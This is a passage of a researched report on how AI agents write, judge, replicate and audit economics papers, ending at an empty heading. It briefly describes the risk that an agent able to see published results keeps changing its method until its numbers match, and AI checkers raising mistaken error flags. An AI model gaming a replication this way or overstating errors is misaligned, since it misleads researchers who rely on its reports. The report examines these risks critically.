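GPT-5.2 also rarely dealt with outliers or left out the periods around the market's opening and close, though a fair number of human teams did. One reason could be that it never saw the trades. The data are confidential, so the model wrote code from a description of them, and the researchers ran it on their own computers. Access to the data may help explain why the two experiments had different results, although the models and questions also differed.

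Three other OpenAI models made much the same choices as GPT-5.2. If thousands of economists come to rely on a few models, their results will probably agree more often, and people could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

### AI models as judges

Grundl also had three AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rank the work. Each compared the code and write-ups within the same 300 groups of four submissions, one from a human team and one from each of the three agents. On average, each reviewer ranked GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Opus 4.6 third and the human researchers last.

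Two of the reviewers were judging their own work, but self-preference can't explain the whole ranking. Claude ranked its own submissions below those of both OpenAI models, and Gemini, which had no submissions, produced the same order. The reviewers could still all favor the way AI models write, with tidy code and a standard set of extra checks. The human teams may also have spent less effort on the write-up than they would have for a journal paper.

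*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington 2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers were too lenient, failed to reward novelty, or favored authors who were famous or came from prestigious institutions. But in the paper's own experiments, AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure King and Worthington could construct. This makes Grundl's ranking harder to dismiss, although writing a useful report on one paper is a different task from choosing fairly between a paper by a person and a paper by an AI model. Human economists could check the ranking by judging some of the 300 groups without knowing who wrote each paper.

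### A thousand automated papers

In both experiments, someone else had chosen the question and supplied the data. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) leaves those steps to AI as well. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) reports that David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist at the University of Zurich, launched the project because most of the world's policies never get a rigorous evaluation. APE generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026.

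In Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes a question about a policy, downloads public data, writes and runs the statistical code, and drafts the paper. It then revises the draft in response to criticism from other models. According to a summary of the project, 11 models from seven companies take part in ranking the ideas, refereeing the drafts, auditing the code and judging the results, and no model evaluates its own work. The project does not allow simulated data, and it publishes its failures along with its finished papers.

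The papers then compete in a tournament against 43 papers by people, nine from the *American Economic Review* and 34 from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two papers at a time and picks the better one without being told which is AI-generated. The project swaps the order of the two papers because language models can favor a paper for its position. The model's instructions, described in *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), are to reward new questions, credible identification and openness about a method's limits, and to mark down papers that fail a placebo test. In a placebo test, a researcher applies the method to a case where the policy can't have had any effect.

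Li (2026) reports in *The Ideation Bottleneck* that the judge preferred the human paper in 82.9% of matches between human and AI papers. The comparison is demanding for the AI papers because the human papers had passed peer review at two leading journals, which reject most submissions, while the AI papers include nearly everything the project produced. A fairer test of ordinary ability would use a random sample of economists' working papers, and the AI papers would probably win more often.

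### Ideas and execution

Grundl's agents did better than people on a question they were given, while APE's papers usually lose to human ones. This may be because AI models are good at carrying out a study but worse at thinking of one. Li tested this by scoring ideas and execution separately for 912 of the APE papers and 41 of the human ones.

To score the ideas, Li had a language model summarize each paper's abstract and introduction in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. To score the execution, Li had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rate each full paper from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

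| | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an exceptional idea | 16.5% | 47.1% | 2.23 |
| Execution overall | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |
| Explaining why an effect arises | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
| Quality of the data | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| Identification | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

Li attributes 71% of the quality gap to ideas and 29% to execution. The 71% is the gap in idea scores (2.23) divided by the sum of the idea and execution gaps (2.23 + 0.90). Squaring the two gaps first, as one would to divide up a variance, raises the share to 86%. Neither percentage measures how many more matches the AI papers would win with better ideas. A paper's standing in the tournament correlates more strongly with its execution score (about 0.40) than with its idea score (about 0.22).

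The percentages also make the idea scores look more reliable than they are. The models' top category is for ideas worthy of the five most prestigious journals, including the *American Economic Review*. One of the two models put 23% of the AI papers and 73% of the human papers in that category. That is about 30 of the 41 human papers, but only nine had appeared in such a journal. Li notes that both models were trained mostly on management publications, with instructions adapted for economics. The models may well be right to rank human ideas above AI ideas, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

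Only seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. The two scores are nearly unrelated, so about a quarter of the human papers, or roughly ten of 41, should do so. The AI papers did about as well as the human ones on robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with slightly different methods or data to see whether the result holds. These checks are systematic and follow standard recipes. The gap in data quality is probably due to access rather than skill, since APE uses only public data, while economists can often get confidential records from governments and companies.

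The AI papers also resemble one another. About 74% of them, but 24% of the human papers, use difference-in-differences, the method Card and Krueger used to compare New Jersey with Pennsylvania. APE looks for policy changes that some places experienced and others didn't, which suit this method. Li thinks relying on this method may limit the papers' ideas, since many interesting questions need an experiment or a different kind of model.

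Zampa found another sign that the agents do better on familiar topics. Zampa measured how much research already existed on topics similar to each paper's by comparing its abstract with about 1.67 million other economics abstracts. AI papers on well-covered topics scored higher in the tournament, but human papers showed no such pattern. An AI judge that simply preferred familiar topics would presumably have favored familiar human papers too, so Zampa regards the result as suggestive evidence that the agents themselves work better where they have more to imitate. However, with just 41 human papers, a pattern among them would be hard to detect.

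An experiment in language technology research suggests that an idea is hard to judge before someone has tried it. In some earlier studies in that field, experts had considered AI-generated ideas more novel than human ones. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from either experts or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. According to infoDOCKET's *The Ideation Execution Gap* (2025), once the ideas had been carried out, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and the gap between the two closed.

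If the same is true in economics, AI ideas could score too high when they are judged from short descriptions. This is probably less of a problem for Li's scores than for scores of untested proposals, because Li's descriptions come from finished papers, so a person or an agent had already carried out each idea.

### Errors in the automated papers

A judge can prefer a paper with a mistake in its code if the text doesn't reveal the mistake. In September 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote in *Verifying the Verifiers* that even they had not known the quality of APE's 1,000 papers, because paying skilled people to review them all would have cost too much. By then they had finished automated scans of all 1,000 and were still analyzing the results.

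They also tested how reliable such scans are. They listed the kinds of error a policy evaluation can contain and measured how many true errors different AI checkers found. By February 2026 the best checkers missed one error in six, whereas the first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, had missed more than two in three. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol missed only one in a hundred.

Those figures measure missed errors and don't cover false alarms. The 99% success rate applies to papers with one error, and checkers find a smaller share when a paper has several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott add that a checker's stated confidence is still too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person can safely skip. However, the lowest price at which a checker finds half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

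As an example of what a checker should examine, they imagine a paper that claims to find an effect of 15 percentage points using US Census data and a particular regression. A checker can compare each part of that claim with the data and code, but this doesn't test the identification. In the DACA example above, the estimate would still be twice the true effect even if every number matched the code.

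A paper can also mislead without containing an error of this kind. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov built a system that starts from statistical patterns that seem to predict stock returns. For each pattern, language models wrote several complete papers, each explaining it with a different theory and supporting citations. The system produced nearly 400 papers in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers indistinguishable human work*.

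Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) present this partly as a warning in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Finance Scholarship*. If a researcher invents a theory after seeing the results and presents it as a prediction, the theory appears confirmed but was never tested. Researchers did this long before AI, but now they can produce several plausible theories for the same pattern with almost no effort and publish the one that sounds best.

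### Furman's Paperwright

Paperwright, the system Jason Furman built to write economics papers from a brief instruction, guards against this by writing and time-stamping a plan for the analysis before it has any results. Furman explains in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that Claude picks a question, reads the literature, gathers the data and writes the paper without further human help. It also runs a simulated peer review and checks every number, quotation and citation against its source. The system delivers the paper with a replication package.

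In one trial, Furman gave the system a short prompt and had a 65-page paper about six hours later, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). He judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal. This is one opinion of one paper, from the person who built the system. Many working papers by economists would also fall short of that standard, so his judgment doesn't mean the system is far below ordinary professional work.

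Furman has posted five of the system's papers, with a warning that nobody has verified them. One, a 65-page paper from October 2, is probably the paper from that trial. It examines whether electricity prices rise after a county gets its first data center. The prompt, which Furman also posted, is about 200 words long. It names the source of the price data, suggests dating each opening by the air permits for backup diesel generators, and specifies the statistical methods. If this was the trial, a person had already supplied the question and much of the design, and the AI mainly had to carry out the study.

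The paper covers 182 counties between 2001 and 2024 and finds no detectable change in household electricity prices over the six years after the first data center opened. The best estimate is a fall of about 0.4%, but the most cautious calculation rules out only falls of more than about 5% and rises of more than about 4.5%. The paper therefore can't rule out a 4% increase, which would cost a household paying $150 a month an extra $72 a year. It also acknowledges that public records do not show how much electricity each data center uses, which matters a great deal in judging the effect on prices.

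Another paper, a 73-page study of who buys US government debt, shows how the time-stamped plan can help. The plan included a test based on surprises in the Treasury's announcements about how much it would borrow. But the Treasury turned out to give so much guidance in advance that the announcements contain almost no news, so the test could not work. The paper reports the failed test in full, although an author seeking a publishable result might have been tempted to leave it out.

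A later run needed less help and less time. On November 18, Furman typed a single sentence asking how the increase in the UK's minimum wage had affected jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later, after teaching a class and eating lunch, he had a 90-page paper, as he told the Technology Policy Institute in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026). It was 25 pages longer than the earlier paper, but neither the extra length nor the shorter time shows that it was better. In an essay published on November 1, Furman had described AI as able to write "decent" economics papers with almost no human input, though he rated its briefings and blog posts more highly.

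## AI as a checker of published economics

A published paper is easier to check than a new one because there is already an answer to compare with. Anyone with the replication package can run the code and see whether it produces the numbers in the paper. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook et al., 2024) reports such checks for 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but about 25% of the studies contained coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. Faulty code can still reproduce a published table because it repeats the same error every time it runs.

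Brodeur (2026) later cautioned that the sample was not random. It favours papers with public data, from journals that make authors share their data and code, so the rest of economics probably does worse.

### 4,452 replication packages

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to expand from 110 papers to 4,452 in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. They downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in the five highest-ranked general economics journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*.

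The workflow has three stages. The first reruns the article's calculations, compares the results with the published findings and tests how sensitive they are to small changes in the data. The second looks for a faster or more accurate way to do the same calculations. The third looks for a new extension that fits the article's goals and assumptions.

In an invented example, an article studies a job-training scheme in ten towns. Employment changed by −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 12 percentage points, an average gain of 1.02 points. The article's table shows 1.20 because someone swapped two digits while typing it. The first stage gets 1.02 from the code and flags a discrepancy, though either number supports a gain of about one point. But the same discrepancy would appear if the table correctly showed 1.02 and the model had mistakenly dropped the town with −0.6, because the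 other nine average 1.20.

The first stage also recalculates the average, leaving out one town at a time. Without the town that gained 12 points, the average is −0.2, so the scheme appears to have reduced employment.

To test whether the gain could be due to chance, the article's code randomly assigns plus and minus signs to the ten changes 100,000 times and counts how often their average is at least as far from zero as the actual average. There are only 1,024 ways to assign ten signs, so the second stage could try them all instead, which would give an exact answer with about a hundredth of the work. If the package also contains wages, the third stage could propose the same analysis for them.

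| Stage | Finding | Articles | Share of 4,452 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Discrepancy in the article or its appendix | 3,460 | 78% |
| Improve | Better programming of the same method | 1,535 | 34% |
| Improve | Better mathematics or a better algorithm | 1,324 | 30% |
| Improve | A calculation more than 10 times faster, by either route | 496 | 11% |
| Extend | An extension that fits the article's assumptions | 923 | 21% |

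### What the discrepancies mean

A discrepancy here is any mismatch between the workflow's calculations and the published findings. The 78% is less alarming than it sounds, because an article with its appendix can contain hundreds of numbers and one mismatch is enough for the article to count. If each article had 500 numbers and each number had a 0.3% chance of not matching, 78% of articles would have at least one mismatch.

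Neither the abstract nor the introduction gives the number of discrepancies that change an article's conclusions. Schwartz and colleagues had a language model evaluate a sample of the articles, focusing on whether the conclusions were stable, but they do not present the workflow as a way to evaluate articles.

They treat successful reproduction as a check that the workflow has understood an article's code. This makes sense for the improvements and extensions, which build on calculations that already work. The check is less helpful for the flags, because there the numbers did not match and either the article or the model could be wrong. If 499 of an article's 500 numbers match, the last one is probably a real mismatch, but if half of them don't match, the model may well have misunderstood the code or the data.

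The abstract and introduction do not give a rate of false alarms either, so the 3,460 are best treated as articles that need checking. The count could also rise or fall, because Schwartz and colleagues are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases, and they had finished fewer of the calculations for appendices than for the articles themselves.

### Estimates that depend on a single unit

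Giordano and colleagues had proposed checking how a finding changes after removing a small amount of data, and had demonstrated the method on nine articles. Schwartz and colleagues applied it to 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, about half, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, meaning the estimate either more than doubled or switched sign.

This does not mean that half of the articles reach fragile conclusions. For a simple average, one unit can have this much influence only if the average is smaller than its standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies by chance. The unit must lie more than n − 1 times the average away from the average, where n is the number of units, and one value that far out pushes the standard error above the average. In the invented article, the average is 1.02 and the standard error is 1.23, so a careful reader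 would not have relied on the estimate anyway.

Many articles report estimates close to zero, for example to show that a policy had no side effects, and such estimates can easily change by more than 100%. But the usual standard errors for regressions can understate the influence of one unusual unit, so some of the 963 articles may have a serious problem. Finding them requires knowing which estimate changed and how much the article relies on it.

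### Improvements, extensions and Anthropic's role

With a tenfold gain in speed, an economist can run a five-day calculation overnight and try many more variations, though the gain matters little for a calculation that took a minute. The better algorithms often made the results more accurate too. These findings are easier to trust than the discrepancies because anyone can run the old and new code and compare the times and answers.

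The value of the 923 extensions is harder to judge, because an extension can follow correctly from an article's assumptions without interesting any economist. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes a similar problem with a different toolkit, for exact calculations across many sciences. Claude found connections between fields that were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and Schwartz had to work with experts to steer it towards questions they cared about.

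Matthew Schwartz, the lead author of the economics paper, is a physicist at Harvard and worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. The paper discloses this and says that Anthropic does not endorse the results. Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro are economists at MIT and Harvard, respectively. Anthropic benefits if economists believe that language models can improve their work, so independent tests would be valuable. Schwartz and colleagues have promised to make the workflow public. Outsiders could then run such tests, ideally on their own articles.

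### Reproducing results without the original code

AI was much worse at checking published economics until recently. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned researchers to check published results without AI, with AI assisting, or with AI leading. The AI-led teams, which used earlier models, reproduced only 37% of the results. AI-assisted teams did better, but no better than teams without AI.

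*Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an automated workflow that reproduced 87% of 92 political science studies, and traces the failures to incomplete replication materials. The studies all use the same statistical method, which makes reproducing them easier to automate than reproducing a mixed set, so the rise from 37% to 87% can't be attributed to better models alone.

By November, AI agents in at least one set of audits had little trouble matching the published numbers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) allowed the main estimates to differ from the published ones by up to 15%, but the actual differences were about the size of rounding. For a few packages, the audits compared the estimates with the output of the authors' own code, which is a less demanding test than matching the printed tables. The agents then tried other defensible ways to do each analysis and had to justify accepting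 or rejecting each one. The audits did not accept an agent's own report of a number as evidence.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Their agents got a paper's original data and a description of its methods, but not its code, its results or the paper itself. The agents had to write the analysis from scratch, and a program compared their output with the published tables cell by cell. Hiding the results is important because an agent that can see them could keep changing its method until its numbers match.

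Kohler and colleagues found the strongest agents quite successful on a sample of 48 social science papers that people had already confirmed were reproducible. They also traced each mismatch to its likely cause. In principle, this can expose a fault that rerunning the code would miss. For example, if a paper describes a sample of adults but the code includes 16-year-olds, rerunning the code reproduces the published number, but an agent that follows the description gets a different one.

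Finance allows an even more demanding test, which is to check published results against data from later years. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study by Muravyev, who used a language model to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases and re-estimated 1,005 of them on later data. If a pattern in stock returns was a fluke, it will still reproduce in the original data but will probably disappear in the new data.

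### Refine and journal refereeing

Refine, the service that Toda tried on Tirole's paper, works more like a referee, reporting possible errors in a manuscript. The Financial Times columnist Soumaya Keynes, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?*, wrote that several of the top five economics journals were already experimenting with it. Schwartz and colleagues checked articles from the same five journals.

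Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, told Keynes that the tool found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed. Golub has an interest in the product, and a "problem" could be anything from a mislabelled variable to a false theorem. His figure also does not show how many of Refine's comments were wrong.

*Can AI do replications?* compares Refine with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on a published article with known faults. One part of the article follows people who moved between clusters of different sizes, and the method is described as an event study, which tracks an outcome before and after an event. GPT-5.2 found that a figure showed the estimates in reverse order and that one calculation wrongly let cluster size change over time. Neither it nor GPT-5.4 found that the method was not a proper event study. GPT-5.2 scored five out of ten and GPT-5.4 scored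 six. Refine found both of the problems that GPT-5.2 found and an error in another figure, but it also missed a fault. This is only one article, but the fault that both GPT models missed was the most basic, since it concerned whether the method suited the question.

### Kahn and the climate paper

The economist Matthew Kahn tried Refine on *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024). The paper estimated that one degree Celsius of warming reduces world GDP by more than 20% in the long run, about ten times the damage economists had previously estimated, and that each extra ton of carbon dioxide causes over $1,200 of harm. Most earlier work used the temperature of individual countries, but Bilal and Känzig used the global average, which is more closely related to extreme weather. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2026.

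Refine returned a 28-page critique, according to EconoTimes. Kahn then re-estimated the effect himself and said the new estimate did not overturn the paper's results. He called this work preliminary, and it does not show that every point in the critique was unimportant. Still, it shows why the length of an AI report is a poor guide to how much is wrong with a paper. To find out, someone has to change the calculation in response to each criticism and see whether the result changes.

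Some objections can't be tested this way. *The paper that breaks climate economics*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a critique by Curtin and Burgess. They argue that no regression of a broad economic measure on a broad climate measure can recover the damage from climate change. They criticize a whole literature, including Bilal and Känzig's paper and a 2021 paper by Kahn and his coauthors.

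Identification is difficult here because data on 150 countries over 60 years would give 9,000 observations but only 60 different values of the global temperature. If an oil crisis happened to follow an unusually warm year, it could affect all 150 countries at once and look like an effect of the heat.

### False alarms

The best checker that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested missed only one error in a hundred, but most of the flags raised by such a checker can still be mistaken. Suppose a paper makes 500 claims, of which five are false. A checker that catches all five and wrongly objects to 2% of the true claims will raise about 15 flags, ten of them mistaken. Ruling out each mistaken flag takes time, often that of someone who knows the subject.

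In November, a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. According to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett 2026), many of the errors were Claude's own. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but most were only screened for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and text written by chatbots, and this screening turned up very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

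Greg Durrett is a computer scientist, so he relied on Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to check a few of the claims about papers Torrey knew. The first error on the list concerned a 2015 paper on the chemical make-up of galaxies. Torrey thought the paper was perhaps generous in saying that its simulations matched observations, but the evidence supported the claim and he did not consider it an error. He thought the AI's correction gave too much weight to a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid relying on. Torrey checked too few claims to estimate how many of the 872 are wrong, but the first entry on a list of major errors should have been one of the most reliable.

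### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Three weeks earlier, in October, the same version of Claude had helped produce a more political list. A website called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* listed 2,035 alleged problems in 138 papers by Saez, Zucman or both, mostly with coauthors. The two economists are known for their estimates of rising inequality and their proposals to tax large fortunes.

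Cowen (2026) linked to the site on October 28 in a blog post with the same title. He thanked an anonymous reader for the work and called for a radical re-evaluation of the research and the policy arguments based on it. The next day, EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) pointed out that the site cites no independent review of its findings as a whole.

Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately. They recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics, and they examined the assumptions behind the conclusions. A third agent then tried to refute each alleged problem, discarded those it refuted, looked for others and graded the rest. It rated 147 as major, or serious enough to change a main result. According to the website, 69% of the papers have "at least one", which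 EconoTimes took to mean at least one problem of any kind. It more likely means at least one major problem, since the average paper has about 15 problems.

One of the alleged major errors is in a July 2026 working paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman on a minimum tax for British households worth more than £100 million. Each household would pay 2% of its wealth a year, minus the income tax it already pays. Tippet and Zucman assume these households pay income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth. The audit instead uses 1.2% for households worth between £100 million and £1 billion, a figure from a study the paper cites.

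The minimum tax for a household worth £200 million is £4 million. It would owe another £3.6 million if it already pays 0.2% (£400,000), but only £1.6 million if it already pays 1.2% (£2.4 million). The change does not affect billionaires, so the total falls by a smaller proportion, from £10.41 billion to £8.01 billion. The dispute is about which tax rate is right for these households, which the audit has not measured. According to EconoTimes, the audit found no response from the authors to this calculation. The paper is a discussion document that had not been peer reviewed.

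Many of the other flags also concern assumptions. One paper counts the whole corporate tax as a cost to shareholders, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. Under the agencies' approach, by the audit's calculation, the top 1%'s tax rate has fallen by eight to ten percentage points since 1950, rather than 13. Economists have argued for decades about who bears this tax, so the paper's choice is not necessarily a mistake.

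Some flags are easier to settle than others. According to the audit, a monthly series on wealth places the March 2020 stock-market crash in January, which anyone can check by looking at the published series. Another flag is only that the AI could not rebuild a paper's numbers from the public files, and the problem could lie in the paper, the files or the AI's work.

The website's most damaging figure is that 703 of the 722 major and moderate errors with a clear direction (97%) exaggerate the paper's claim. Honest mistakes should not be so one-sided, so this would be strong evidence of bias if the flags were correct and the search even-handed. But the third agent graded each problem by how far it undermines the paper's main claim. An error that understates the claim doesn't undermine it, so the agent could easily have graded such an error as minor, which would leave it out of the 722.

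The auditors may also have looked harder for reasons to doubt each claim than for reasons to strengthen it. Running the same audit on papers by economists who find smaller increases in inequality would help separate these explanations. If 97% of the errors in those papers also exaggerated the papers' claims, the figure would reflect the audit's method more than anything particular to Saez and Zucman.

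## What publication and hiring records show

By autumn 2026 AI had visibly changed how economists wrote their papers, but an effect on how many papers they produced, or on whom they hired, is much harder to find. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) looked for such an effect in the acknowledgments, where authors thank the people who helped them.

Scott Wallsten heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. He used all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued from 2018 through October 2026. Many prominent economists circulate their work through the NBER, a private American organization.

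### Fewer thanks to research assistants

Language models read every acknowledgment and recorded whether the authors thanked a person for research assistance and whether they reported using AI. Claude carried out the study under Wallsten's direction, from downloading the pages to drafting the text. Wallsten finalized the plan on October 15 and published the paper on November 4. At two minutes per acknowledgment, a human assistant would have needed about 390 hours for the reading alone, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work.

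Wallsten changed the plan 40 times and logged which results had already been seen each time, so readers can judge whether any change was made to suit the results. A parallel study using a different AI system found the same pattern, though two language models could misread an unusual acknowledgment in the same way.

The share of NBER papers that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 37% afterwards. The NBER issues roughly 1,300 papers a year, so the difference is about 40 a year.

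The fall is largest when measured from 2021 or 2022, when thanks were most common. They may have peaked then because economists hired more help during the pandemic, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

| Papers after ChatGPT's release compared with | Fall in the share thanking an assistant | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All papers from 2018 to 2022 | about 3 points | significant |
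| Papers from 2018 and 2019 only | about 2.5 points | p = 0.04 |
| The same, adjusted for later revisions | about 2 points | p = 0.08 |
| Earlier papers, holding field, team size and revision status fixed | 3.3 points | p < 0.001 |
| Earlier papers by the same authors | 4.1 points | p < 0.001 |

A p-value of 0.08 means that if nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Economists usually want less than 5%. The adjustment for revisions matters because authors sometimes add a credit when they revise a paper, and the newest papers have had little time for that. The median revision comes 13 months after a paper first appears.

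The fall is largest when authors are compared with their own earlier papers, but part of it could be due to experience. Wallsten found that papers with a more experienced senior author thank assistants less often, and everyone who published in both periods was further into their career in the second.

Papers that still thank assistants thank as many as before, and each assistant is thanked in no more papers. If AI had let one assistant do the work of two, we might expect to see fewer assistants, each thanked in more papers.

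### Differences between fields

Wallsten also compared papers from 2025 and 2026 with those from 2018 to 2024 in each of the NBER's 20 research programs. Thanks fell by 10.0 percentage points in Asset Pricing (the study of how markets value shares and bonds), 7.9 in Monetary Economics, 5.1 in Economic Fluctuations and Growth, and 4.8 in Public Economics. Each fall is statistically significant on its own. With 20 programs, one might look significant by luck, but probably not four, and the fall in Asset Pricing remains significant after correcting for all 20 tests.

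It's less clear that AI caused these falls. None of the 2026 papers in Asset Pricing reported using AI, and only 3% to 4% did in the other three programs. Thanks also fell less in programs where statements about AI became more common.

The NBER's Technical Working Papers, a small series mostly about statistical methods, are the exception. In 2026, authors thanked an assistant in only 2 of its 28 papers and reported using AI in 8, mostly for drafting and coding. In earlier years, 29% to 52% of the papers thanked an assistant in their acknowledgments. Even if the true rate were still 29%, a count of two or fewer would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. But Wallsten noticed this after looking through every program, and among 20 programs, at least one result this unlikely would appear by chance about one time in ten.

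The researchers who wrote those 28 papers still used assistants on other work. They thanked one in 39% of the 18 other NBER papers they issued that year. They may have used AI where the work was mostly programming and writing, and people for the rest.

### What an acknowledgment leaves out

An acknowledgment doesn't show how much work an assistant did. Suppose 100 economists each employ an assistant for 1,000 hours on a paper, and AI then cuts this to 200 hours. Demand for assistants' time has fallen by 80%, but all 100 papers still thank one. Acknowledgments can also fall while hiring stays the same, if economists become less careful about thanking their assistants. Some assistants also do enough to become coauthors, so they are no longer listed in the acknowledgments.

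Authors can also use both AI and a research assistant on the same paper. In one NBER paper, Agrawal and Gans thank a research assistant by name and say they used two language models for research support.

Publication records are also slow to show AI's effects, because an economist may start a project years before the working paper appears. AI tools that could carry out a long empirical task with little supervision arrived only in 2025, so many papers from 2026 describe work that research assistants did before those tools existed.

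Wallsten adds that people take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, as companies did with mainframe computers. An economist who replaces an assistant with a model has to learn how to specify, check and supervise the model's work. Wallsten concludes that the record so far is evidence against fast replacement of assistants but provides little evidence about a slow reorganization.

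### How a detector recognizes AI writing

About one NBER paper in twenty now discloses AI use, but the text of the papers suggests that many more used it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran a commercial AI-text detector called Pangram on every NBER working paper and on the economics papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. By summer 2026, the detector was flagging at least one 300-word window in about 25% of new NBER papers and almost 50% of new economics papers on arXiv. It flagged almost no papers from 2022, and the share flagged began to rise sharply in 2025.

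The developers of such a detector need many examples of human and AI writing on the same subjects. They start with text that a person must have written, such as an article from before 2020, and ask a language model to imitate it. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's demonstration, the model gets a paper's title, the name of the section and the first 60 words of a passage, and must write about 550 more words in the same scholarly style. A neural network then learns to distinguish the imitation from the original. The developers test it on human text it hasn't seen, add the passages it misclassified to the training data and retrain it.

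One of his examples comes from a paper on pollution complaints in China. One continuation describes local officials and their incentives in general terms, and the other gives the percentage of firms the researchers assigned to treatment in different groups of cities. Goldsmith-Pinkham lets his readers guess which is which, but the one with the numbers is presumably human, because a model could not have inferred the design of the experiment from the 60 words it was given.

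A detector can miss AI text or wrongly flag human text, and Pangram's developers set the threshold high to avoid the second error. False flags matter a great deal when one is enough to count a whole paper. A 12,000-word paper has 40 windows, so if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written windows at random, about a third of human-written papers of that length would have at least one flag. At 0.1%, about 4% would. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2022, so its false-flag rate on economics papers must have been far below 1%.

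This check is reassuring, but it covers only writing from before ChatGPT. Economists who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, and a detector could then wrongly flag their own prose as AI-written. Goldsmith-Pinkham disclosed that Pangram gave him $5,000 in credits to use the detector.

The 25% and 50% are shares of papers, not of text. One flagged window is 2.5% of a 12,000-word paper, and it could be an abstract that a non-native speaker asked ChatGPT to polish. The flags also don't show who did the analysis, since an economist could have Claude write all the code and still write every sentence of the paper themselves.

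### Why so few authors disclose AI use

If about 5% of recent NBER papers disclose AI use and 25% contain text the detector flags, at most a fifth of the flagged papers disclose it. The true share is probably lower, because some authors disclose only help with code. Disclosure rules are inconsistent and easy to miss, so a missing disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that an author is hiding something.

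Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, looked up the AI policies of the 50 highest-ranked journals in RePEc, a database of economics research. For 34, the only policy was the publisher's, which authors may not see when they submit a paper. Wiley, for example, requires authors to disclose AI use in all its journals, but he found no mention of this in the submission instructions for *Econometrica*. Another four journals had no public requirement that he could find, which leaves 12 with their own guidance.

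Journals also differ in what authors must report. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review*, asks authors to describe during submission any use of AI in preparing a manuscript, including for editing. Readers may never see this disclosure. The *Journal of Labor Economics* asks for a note in the acknowledgments, but only if a model wrote or substantially rewrote text. Someone who used ChatGPT to fix the grammar would have to tell the AEA but probably not the *Journal of Labor Economics*.

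Authors release most working papers before a journal's rules apply to them. Goldsmith-Pinkham, who had to add a statement to his own submission to the *Journal of Econometrics*, doesn't object to disclosure, but he would like editors to explain what decision it is meant to inform.

The gap also exists outside economics. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found AI writing in 29% of those from 2026, and fewer than 5% disclosed it. They identified few universities with an AI policy that explicitly covered dissertation research.

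### The number of papers

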